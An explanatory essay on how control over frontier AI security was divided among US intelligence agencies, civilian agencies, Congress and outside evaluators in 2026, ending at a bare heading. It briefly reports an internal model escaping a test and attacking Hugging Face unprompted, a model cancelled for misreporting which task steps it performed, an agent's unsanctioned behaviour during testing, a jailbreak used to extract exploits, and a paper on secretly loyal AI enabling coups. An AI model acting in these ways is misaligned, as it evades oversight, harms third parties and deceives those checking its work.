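# Dividing control over frontier AI security among intelligence agencies, civilian agencies, legislatures and outside evaluators

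## What security measures for frontier AI are, and how they gather power

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2026, frontier models include OpenAI's GPT-6 series and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Few organisations can afford to build such models, and most of the leading ones are American companies. During 2026 the US government began to intervene directly in who sees these models, when they are released and who may use them.

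A security measure for frontier AI is any step that a government or company takes to stop people from stealing a model, misusing it, or releasing it while it is still dangerous. Each step also gives some power to whoever carries it out.

### The measures

The most basic measure is to guard the weights, the files of numbers produced by training, which are for practical purposes the model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own machines and retrain it. Developers keep the weights of closed models on servers they control, while anyone can download and modify an open-weight model. Developers add most safeguards themselves, such as classifiers that screen out dangerous requests. But the AI policy writer Anton Leicht points out in *Locked Down* (August 2026) that people who hold the weights can train such guardrails away.

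Pre-release access lets a government examine a model before the developer releases it. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, has done much of this work. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, as Edwards reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). Developers often supply a version with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can measure what the model can do. Some testing is classified, which means officials run it in secure facilities and may keep the methods, thresholds and results secret.

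A developer can supply a dangerous model to a list of trusted users without selling it to everyone. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic supplied the model to more than 40 companies and organisations, which began securing their own systems, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

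A release hold is a formal or informal government act that delays, limits or withdraws a model's release. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, recounts that Anthropic could not easily comply for foreigners alone, so it cut off every customer. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, says the shutdown lasted nineteen days. Other holds leave fewer written records. According to Leicht, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 models after officials simply told it to wait.

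### The dangers behind them

Officials cite cyberattacks more than any other danger, and the evidence for this danger is now strong. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which describes tests on a simulated company network with tight security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In April, AISI had reported the first success by any model against a small, weakly defended network.

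The models started with a network connection and no login credentials, and had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The set-up favoured the attacker because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Still, $168 is very little for such an attack, and the models advanced from the weakly defended network to this one in about eight months.

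OpenAI reserves its "Critical" cyber rating for models that can, among other things, devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. In August, it said it could not rule out that rating for Astra.

Other dangers have less public evidence. Leicht expects dangers in biology to come next, since developers are now applying the techniques that worked for software to the life sciences. He also recalls an internal OpenAI model that broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone instructing it to. Guarding weights and vetting users does little to prevent that kind of accident, which can happen at the developer before a model is released.

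### The American bodies

US law and custom distinguish intelligence agencies, which collect secret information or run secret operations, from civilian agencies, which stand outside the military and intelligence services. The bodies that matter most here are these:

- The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks.
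- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the civilian agency that helps to defend federal offices, banks, power plants and other essential services.
- CAISI tests models and develops ways of measuring them; in autumn 2026 the administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.
- The National Cyber Director coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House.
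- The Director of National Intelligence heads the intelligence agencies and advises the president; Jay Clayton, who holds the post, also became the White House's "AI czar" in October, as KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) records.
- Congressional committees, including one for intelligence in each chamber, write the laws that govern these agencies and question their officials.
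- The Government Accountability Office audits federal programmes on behalf of Congress.

### Five powers

A security measure can confer any of five powers, and it helps to keep them apart:

- To know: to learn what a model can do, ideally before others do.
- To decide: to set the threshold for concern, judge which models cross it, and choose the trusted users.
- To block: to delay, limit or withdraw a release.
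- To use: to run the model for one's own purposes, such as defending a network or attacking one.
- To review: to check, with access to the evidence, whether the holders of the other powers used them properly.

Power is concentrated when a small group gains control that others can no longer inspect, refuse or reverse. A body has this kind of control if it can know about frontier AI systems, make decisions about them, block them and use them, and nobody else can review what it does.

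The NSA gained several of these powers within a few months in 2026. In April it was already using Mythos Preview, while CISA, which warns the industries most exposed to attack, had received a briefing but had no access to the model. In June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which the NSA's director decides which systems are "covered frontier models", meaning models past a classified threshold of cyber capability. The NSA's director consults CISA's director, among other officials, according to the order's text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

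In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an industry audience, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that the agency was already experimenting with versions of Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. So the agency that judges whether a model's hacking ability is dangerous also has a use for that ability.

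Review has mostly depended on what the agencies choose to share. In June, Defense One reported that Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the director of the NSA, which he helps oversee, had told him Mythos broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. The same month, Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test findings. If the reports in Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) are right, Congress and the public lost one of their few independent sources of information on what the models can do.

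The April access may not have led to the June appointment, since the NSA's long experience with hacking would explain both. The agency also gained no formal power to block models. The order rules out mandatory licensing, and the Commerce Department imposed the hold on Anthropic's models. Leicht expects the blocking to happen informally. He argues that once officials see a model first and have up to thirty days with it, they will notice that they could act. Without forbidding a release, they can delay it by running the tests slowly or returning a call on Monday instead of Friday.

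### Leicht's case for dividing control

Leicht claims more broadly that governments will take control of frontier AI whatever their critics say. States have usually taken charge of technologies that threatened their hold on force, from tanks to supercomputers. He thinks encryption was an exception because it was too hard to control. Frontier AI depends on big data centres, advanced chips and nervous investors, and a government can put pressure on all of them. The control could also last, because a government with the best models could use them to monitor chips and watch anyone trying to catch up.

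Leicht calls it entirely fair for a security official to ask whether a paying customer will find a jailbreak, a way of talking the model past its safeguards, or whether somebody will steal the weights from a badly protected data centre. Companies can answer only that there probably won't be many jailbreaks and that copying the model would take a while. Leicht does not expect these answers to satisfy an intelligence official or a frightened politician.

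Because he thinks this case is too strong to defeat directly, he proposes dividing the resulting control in three ways. One division is between intelligence and civilian agencies. He argues that secrecy reinforces itself because, once the important facts are classified, agencies with clearances argue that only they understand the problem, and outsiders cannot check. Keeping civilian agencies involved preserves some chance of political correction.

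Control over frontier AI security is also divided between the executive and the legislature. Leicht wants Congress to pass even a minimal law soon, and favours the FRONTIER Act, a bill that provides for independent verification organizations, which are outside evaluators licensed by the government. He argues that waiting for a crisis could make matters worse, as he thinks it did with the PATRIOT Act. Congress passed that law in a hurry after the attacks of September 2001, and in his view it gave the executive more power when it might have set limits.

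The last division is between government and third parties. If outside evaluators become better than the NSA at testing models, officials can no longer justify central control by saying that nobody else has the skill. Leicht also thinks many officials would be glad to hand the job over.

The claim of inevitability is the weakest part of Leicht's argument. He reports that opponents inside the administration delayed the executive order and shortened the period for government review, and the government later lifted its June restrictions on Anthropic. He replies that some control usually remains after each retreat. That fits the record so far, but it covers less than a year.

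In August, Leicht cited CAISI's revival as a sign that a competent civilian office can regain influence. But by November the office had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Such an office is still civilian but has little independence from the president, and separating intelligence agencies from civilian ones does not fix that. Leicht concedes that none of his proposals would survive a government determined to break them.

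### What could go wrong with one holder

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the gravest reason to worry about even those agencies that answer to elected leaders. Even dictators have needed soldiers who obey and civil servants who turn up for work, which has spread power around. Sufficiently advanced AI could remove that need, and the paper describes three risk factors.

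The first is singular loyalty, where leaders replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only those leaders. The second is secret loyalty, where someone builds a hidden allegiance into AI systems, which pass their security tests and later act on that allegiance. The third is exclusive access, where a few people control AI that surpasses human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. Exclusive access makes the other two worse, because the people who have it can use the AI to plan a takeover or to plant loyalties that nobody else can detect.

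All three factors require AI much more capable than the systems of early 2025, and the two kinds of loyalty matter only once armies or governments rely on AI. Of the three, security measures can directly produce only exclusive access. A release hold can leave only the developer and a few officials with access to a model, and a very short list of trusted users has nearly the same effect.

But the argument also supports some government access. The paper lists the heads of AI companies among the most likely plotters, alongside heads of state and military officials. A developer that shows its best model to nobody has exclusive access to it, and giving a government tester access ends that. On this view, the important questions are how many independent bodies have access and whether any one of them can exclude the others.

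In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Dean Ball argues that a government monopoly on frontier AI could have frightening results for civil liberties, even without a coup and whoever the president is. He fears a future in which officials test models that the public has never heard of against standards that nobody may disclose. Ball was the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan and was about to join OpenAI when he gave the interview, so he had a stake in how much pressure the government puts on developers.

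Ball also argues that closed decision-making is less competent. He compares a society to a computer with many processors, all working at once on what a new technology means, and says closed decision-making switches most of them off. He describes American policy in mid-2026 as the improvised work of about 20 people, 15 of them without much background in AI, and complains that the June restrictions came with about 90 minutes' notice. He also denies that openness reduces security at all. That seems too strong, because publishing which attacks a model can carry out, and against what, would help some attackers. His argument works well enough without this claim.

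### The case for central control

A defender of central control can accept much of this and still object that divided control would be too slow in an emergency. The faster model's median Zero Energy run lasted less than a day. Several agencies, a congressional committee and an outside evaluator would struggle to agree in that time. Even Asterisk's essay *AI policy must fail gracefully*, which favours spreading authority beyond the executive, concedes that doing so can slow down good policy.

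Dividing control may also weaken security, because each additional body with access is another place from which a model can escape or an outsider can get in. Mythos was meant only for a restricted group, but unauthorised users reached it through a third-party contractor, according to an incident summary in the OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). AISI, a specialist tester, has also published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during one of its own cyber tests, and in October 2026 it described changes to its security and the work still to do.

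A government can benefit from keeping test findings secret. The columnist in Semafor's *View* suggests that the real purpose of the American testing scheme is to give the government a head start that could help with both cyber offence and defence, and that any government would want to keep private. Sharing the findings widely would end that lead.

Civilian agencies may also lack the resources to share control effectively. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, and CISA has lost more than a third of its workforce. Giving either agency a veto in an emergency might delay decisions without improving them much. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar themselves accept centralisation where it is necessary to reduce other risks. De Mooy, who objects to the secrecy of the American scheme, agrees that security review before release is reasonable in principle,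 because governments have reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses for decades.

These objections are serious, but they don't apply equally to all five powers. Speed matters most for blocking, and the official who can suspend a model for a few days doesn't also have to be the one who sets the threshold beforehand or audits the decision afterwards. Leaks are mainly a risk from people who hold the weights or run the model without safeguards, and an auditor can read test results in a secure room without doing either. Central control can also be fast but clumsy. The June order took effect almost immediately, and parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5.

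## Who decided on model releases in the United States in 2026

No federal statute specifies who may approve or stop the release of a frontier model in the United States. When Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the company alone chose who would get access. Over the next eight months, officials gained a say in such decisions, once through a written order and otherwise mostly through requests.

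Some of this is documented in the executive order, a leaked draft of it and the companies' announcements. Accounts of who persuaded whom come almost entirely from reporters' anonymous sources, several of whom worked in the administration or in the industry it was trying to vet.

### Mythos and the dispute over testing

The first companies with access to Mythos included Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. Anthropic then proposed adding roughly 70 organisations, which would have more than doubled the number of users, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic's Mythos Expansion* (2026). An unnamed administration official told Lowenkron and Anderson that the White House opposed the plan (*Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*). Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that officials feared Anthropic lacked the computing power to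 serve more users without hurting the government's use of the model.

Anthropic replied that computing power was not a constraint and that it was still discussing new users with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). None of these reports mentions a legal basis for the objection. If the Journal's sources are right, the government was acting partly like a big customer protecting its supply, even while the Pentagon fought Anthropic in court.

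CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, was in a weak position by then. In April the White House removed its head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. On 5 May, under a new director, Chris Fall, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the announcement from CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls CAISI the industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI. Staff from other agencies could join the evaluations. The agreements allowed for classified testing but did not give CAISI the power to stop a model's release.

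The announcement disappeared from the website within days. *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the link led to an error message when Reuters checked it on 11 May, and later to CAISI's home page. The reason for the removal is not well documented. Lawfare, citing the Washington Post, attributes it to "sensitivity" in the White House. A source told Axios, for *AI executive action stalled by infighting*, that CAISI staff were given no explanation for the instruction to remove the announcement.

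*In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku of the Post, described an administration split over a plan to give intelligence agencies a bigger part in evaluating models. The article relied on anonymous sources, one of whom called the contest between Commerce officials and national security aides a "knife fight". According to Defense One's summary of the article (2026), the White House had proposed putting an evaluation centre inside the intelligence community, and Commerce was resisting. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* counts a pro-industry camp as a third faction.

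Officials disagreed publicly about how strict vetting should be. Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, said officials were studying a process for AI like the one for approving new drugs. Other officials, including the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, quickly played this down, and Hassett later said nobody wanted a giant new bureaucracy. But only the anonymous accounts support the claim that Commerce and the intelligence agencies were fighting over who should do the vetting.

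### Executive Order 14409

President Trump called off the signing of an order on AI security hours before it was due to take place on 21 May. He told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* prints the full draft and relays reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI czar, had taken the industry's objections to Trump the night before. According to other reports, Trump cancelled because the top chief executives could not attend. He signed a revised order on 2 June.

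Section 3 of that order, published on the White House website, covers frontier models and gives three departments 60 days to do the work: the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA's director), and Homeland Security (through CISA's director). They must consult the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's science and technology adviser, and the Commerce Secretary (through NIST's director), but they don't need these officials' agreement. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* points out that the order never names CAISI, although CAISI had been testing models since the Biden administration.

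Clause (a) calls for a classified process to measure models' cyber capabilities and for a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and other Defense Department representatives. It is unclear whether the director only sets the threshold or also rules on each model. The lobbying firm BGR reads the clause as giving the NSA the final determination. Either way, Commerce no longer has a role in this clause, even as an agency to be consulted. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so officials decide how much a company learns about its own result.

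Under the voluntary framework in clause (b), a developer may ask the government whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get it early. The text counts the 30 days back from the release to "other trusted partners", although Axios describes them as a period before public release. The clause sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model before the public does, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days. It refers throughout to "the Federal Government" and does not specify which agency receives the model or helps to choose the partners.

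Clause (c) says that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. But section 5 of the order preserves whatever authority other laws already give each department, and adds that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. Clause (c) therefore does not protect a developer that Commerce or another department compels under an older law.

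The order also doesn't say what should happen if the tests show that a model is too dangerous to release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), three days after signing it Trump issued a memorandum directing the national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. The NSA was already interested in using such models, and now it had a formal instruction to do so.

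The signed text differs little from the May draft on the points that allocate power:

| | May draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Commerce's place among those consulted | NIST's director | The Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director |
| Who makes the determination in clause (a) | The NSA's director | The NSA's director |
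| Mandatory licensing | Disclaimed | Disclaimed in the same words |

This comparison casts doubt on part of the reporting about the order's origins. *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had pushed for the language against mandatory licensing, and who credited Sacks with the 30-day window and with keeping the framework voluntary. But the May draft already contained the licensing clause word for word, and its framework was already voluntary. The two men may have won those points earlier, since *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) had reported on 8 May that the order would not require government approval. The texts do show that the window shrank after Sacks reportedly intervened.

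BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had won the delay but lost overall, because Trump signed practically the same document. Commerce gained even less from the redraft, which added its secretary to the list of people to consult but left the determination to the NSA.

### The hold on Anthropic's models

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a power that the order had not changed. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with heavy safeguards, while Mythos 5, with fewer, went to a small group of partners for defensive work. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received the department's directive to suspend access to Fable 5. The directive gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to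 Fable 5* (2026).

The directive was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs an export licence for something it might otherwise do without one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department fairly often sends such letters to chip makers about particular Chinese customers. The government did not publish this letter, so Just Security inferred its likely legal basis from press reports.

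Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) later set out the two grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when an item might be diverted to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

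Commerce had to stretch both grounds to cover this case. It had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill that would let it control remote access. A rule about the military intelligence services of certain countries also seems a poor basis for restricting every foreign national in the world, including those Anthropic employs. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the worry about foreign intelligence services some factual basis, but says the restriction's worldwide reach had no precedent. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

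The trigger, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), was a report by Amazon researchers. They had used prompts to get past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that when it repeated the exercise on other models, less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the older and smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit.

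Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the government published no evidence outsiders could use to check it. The company also reported that CAISI had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI could not publish its own report because, according to Transformer, the administration had stopped it from releasing its model assessments that month.

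Commerce lifted the restriction in two steps. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. His letter did not mention any exemption for Fable 5. He credited "significant progress" in Anthropic's work with the government on the risks (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether, citing a review of the diversion risks by his department's export-control bureau (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). He also wrote on X that Commerce had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

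Anthropic made several concessions. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. For future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, it promised the government expanded early access to the model and its safeguards. It also promised a significant amount of computing power, and staff to work with the government's testers.

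Anthropic describes these commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals. But according to DW, a letter from Lutnick that Reuters saw said he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to a list of steps. Although the executive order had made early access voluntary, Anthropic could hardly refuse it after nineteen days without its best models on sale.

Anthropic said in its statement of 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in statute, but that this directive did not meet that standard.

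### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI seems to have received a request rather than a formal order. The National Cyber Director's office and the White House's science and technology policy office asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners, according to a source quoted in Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

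On 24 June Lutnick discussed the model with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to the same Axios story, Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. Tom's Hardware, also citing unnamed sources, reported that Lutnick warned Altman not to release the model without approval.

OpenAI confirmed in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that it was starting with a limited preview for a small group at the government's request, and that it had told the government who was taking part. Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026), which put the first group at 20 partners.

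CAISI tested the model while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the green light, and OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official disputed the term "green light", citing the order's clause on licensing and saying, "No such permission is required or granted."

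The official had a good legal case. Nobody has pointed to a statute that obliged OpenAI to wait, and the company called its cooperation voluntary. According to Axios' source, OpenAI had also been working with the administration on the release since before the Anthropic directive, so fear of the same treatment can't be the whole explanation for its cooperation. But by the time of the call, the Commerce Secretary had already taken a rival's models off the market with a single letter, and Altman had to consider what would happen if he refused.

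Such a request is also hard to contest. A company can challenge a licence requirement in court, as Anthropic's customer did, but in this case there was no order to challenge, and the White House denied having decided anything. Both developers asked for a codified process instead. According to Axios, OpenAI said that this kind of government access should not become the long-term default.

### Whose advice counted

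The Commerce Department signed the letters to Anthropic, and its testing office examined both companies' models, but Transformer argues that the decision to block Anthropic's models came out of a "war of influence" among people with access to the president rather than from the department. These people were Sacks, Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, and CAISI seems to have tested it days before the shutdown, but Transformer found little sign that the results affected the decision.

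Bessent and Wiles later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access, while Baasch argued for terms closer to what Sacks and the industry wanted. The advisers' influence therefore helped to reopen access as well as to close it. Sacks had no formal authority over these decisions, because he had left his White House post and co-chaired a council of outside advisers.

The published accounts also show little sign of the intelligence agencies' involvement. Transformer repeats a list, first published by Politico, of the officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos, all of them from the White House, the Treasury or Commerce. A press list is weak evidence of who was absent, and intelligence officials might well take care to stay off one. Still, nothing in the accounts of June suggests that the NSA's new authority over covered frontier models decided either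 case. The agencies had until 1 August to build the process in which the NSA would use that authority.

Transformer's account relies heavily on other outlets' reporting and hedges its most important claims. Testing may also have mattered more for GPT-5.6 than for Anthropic's models, since OpenAI launched it publicly only after CAISI had done its work. Even so, the dispute in May was about which agency should evaluate models, while in June a handful of advisers could apparently decide on a release regardless of what the evaluators found. The National Cyber Director's office was supposed to coordinate the response, but Lawfare had already questioned whether it was doing so.

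### The Accord and the task force

In August the administration completed the voluntary framework the order called for, but did not publish it. Developers kept making most release decisions themselves. Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) reports that on 29 September OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model was less honest than its predecessor about which steps of a task it had carried out. The company cited its own safety standards. OpenAI was also under pressure, having just apologised for hacking Australian government websites in June.

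The same day, Trump and six AI companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. The companies promised internal controls, independent audits and oversight by a board committee. The Accord is voluntary and says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding". The Accord leaves developers to decide whether to release a model, and it did not withdraw or clarify the export-control power that Commerce had claimed in June.

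On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. None of the four comes from the Treasury, Homeland Security or Commerce, which all had roles under the June order. The group reports to Trump and Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026).

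Clayton's appointment put an intelligence chief at the head of AI policy without clearly giving his agencies new authority. According to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, Trump asked the group to coordinate federal efforts and write a report within 120 days, but did not say what powers it would have. Clayton is a lawyer and former financial regulator with no background in the technology industry, and he became intelligence chief only in August. Sacks and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, still advise the president on AI, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026).

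Gold's *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (2026) reported that by mid-October the group was concentrating on ways to use current law to make AI companies behave responsibly. It is unclear how much that would allow, given how far Commerce had stretched current law in June. The Justice Department has since set up its own task force to coordinate its AI cases and deal with Clayton's group. Under its founding memo, prosecutors should, when asked, notify the task force before opening AI investigations or seeking charges, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). None of the six functions listed in the memo concerns model releases.

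In early December Clayton's group and the companies met to discuss how to carry out the Accord. According to the White House statement in iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies committed to setting up their internal teams and hiring outside auditors by the end of 2026, and want the board committees to meet by 31 January 2027. The task force's report is due on 1 February.

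## How the number of approvals changes mistakes and abuses

In June 2026 the Commerce Department took Anthropic's models off the market on its own authority, while its secretary reportedly wanted every relevant part of the government to approve GPT-5.6. Nobody had written down how many approvals a release needed. An approval rule specifies how many bodies, and which ones, must agree before an action can go ahead. Reviewers can mistakenly clear a dangerous model or hold back a safe one, and a rule that reduces one mistake usually increases the other.

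*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) analysed this trade-off for organisations that screen investment projects. In a hierarchy, as the paper uses the term, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer in a chain approves it. In a polyarchy, a project that one reviewer rejects can go to another, and a single approval is enough. If the reviewers are equally accurate and judge independently, a polyarchy always accepts more of both the good and the bad projects than a hierarchy does.

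### A worked example

Suppose three bodies review a frontier model. Each has a probability d = 20% of wrongly clearing a dangerous model and a probability s = 10% of wrongly holding back a safe one. These rates are invented for illustration, and real ones would be hard to measure.

| Approvals needed for release | Chance of releasing a dangerous model | Chance of holding a safe model |
|---|---|---|
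| All three | d³ = 0.8% | 1 − (1 − s)³ = 27.1% |
| Any two | 3d²(1 − d) + d³ = 10.4% | 3s²(1 − s) + s³ = 2.8% |
| Any one | 1 − (1 − d)³ = 48.8% | s³ = 0.1% |

A single reviewer would release 20% of dangerous models and hold 10% of safe ones. Requiring approval from two of the three bodies lowers both rates. Requiring all three approvals almost eliminates dangerous releases but holds more than a quarter of safe models. Letting any one body approve a release would almost never hold a safe model, but it would release nearly half of the dangerous ones.

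Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, give the general formula for the chance of release. If n bodies vote, release requires k approvals and each body approves with probability p, that chance is the sum of C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ for every j from k to n, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j bodies out of n. For a dangerous model p is d, and for a safe one it is 1 − s.

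The best rule depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm they do. If one model in ten is dangerous and the error rates are those above, requiring all three approvals is better than requiring a majority only if releasing a dangerous model does at least 23 times as much harm as releasing a safe one does good. People who agree about how accurate the testers are can still want different rules, because someone who fears a catastrophic cyberattack will easily accept that ratio, while someone who thinks the worst likely result is a few more software exploits won't.

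This calculation treats a hold as permanent. The hold on Anthropic's models lasted nineteen days, which did much less harm than never releasing them would have, and short holds make a strict rule easier to justify. But a strict rule also affects which models developers submit for review. Sah and Stiglitz point out that a hierarchy must offer inventors bigger rewards for accepted projects, because fewer of their projects get through. The American testing framework is voluntary, and a developer who expects reviewers to hold 27% of safe models has a good reason to stay out of it.

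### When the reviewers share their evidence

These figures hold only if the three bodies make their mistakes independently. Suppose they all read one agency's test report and accept its conclusion. If the report is wrong, all three are wrong. The chance of releasing a dangerous model then returns to 20%, and the chance of holding a safe one returns to 10%, under any of the approval rules.

Partial dependence also does a lot of damage. If the bodies all copy one test in half of the cases and judge independently in the rest, requiring all three approvals releases a dangerous model 10.4% of the time (half of 20% plus half of 0.8%). Requiring a majority of fully independent bodies to approve releases dangerous models at the same rate, but holds only 2.8% of safe models, compared with 18.6% for the partly dependent bodies.

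Adding reviewers can't remove the errors they share. If all the bodies copy the result of one test half the time, the chance of releasing a dangerous model can't fall below 10%, however many bodies there are. With nine independent bodies and a majority rule, the chance falls to about 2%. Sah and Stiglitz show that a large enough committee of independent reviewers would make almost no mistakes, given a suitable threshold.

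Government bodies can lose their independence in several ways, most obviously by relying on the same data. If the NSA runs the classified tests and other agencies see only its conclusions, their agreement adds little. Even separate testers get their version of the model from the developer, so a flawed version could mislead all of them.

The effect of sharing staff is harder to judge. CAISI's May agreements let staff from other agencies join its evaluations. This probably makes each evaluation better, since few people in government know how to do the work, but it also means several agencies may later rely on the same people's judgement. Pooling is worthwhile if it reduces the error rate enough. For example, one pooled team that clears only 5% of dangerous models does better than a majority vote among independent bodies that each clear 20%.

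Agencies that report to the same president may test independently and disagree freely about routine cases, but give the same answer when the president or a close adviser wants a particular result. A record of past disagreements would therefore overstate their independence in the cases that matter most. Presidential advisers reportedly played a role in the June decisions, so this concern has some practical basis.

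Appointments can also make reviewers similar even if nobody gives them orders. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found that the quality of managers varies more over time when the power to appoint them is more centralised. By the same reasoning, if one person chooses the head of every reviewing body, a run of poor appointments could weaken all the reviews at once.

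### How many bodies a faction must control

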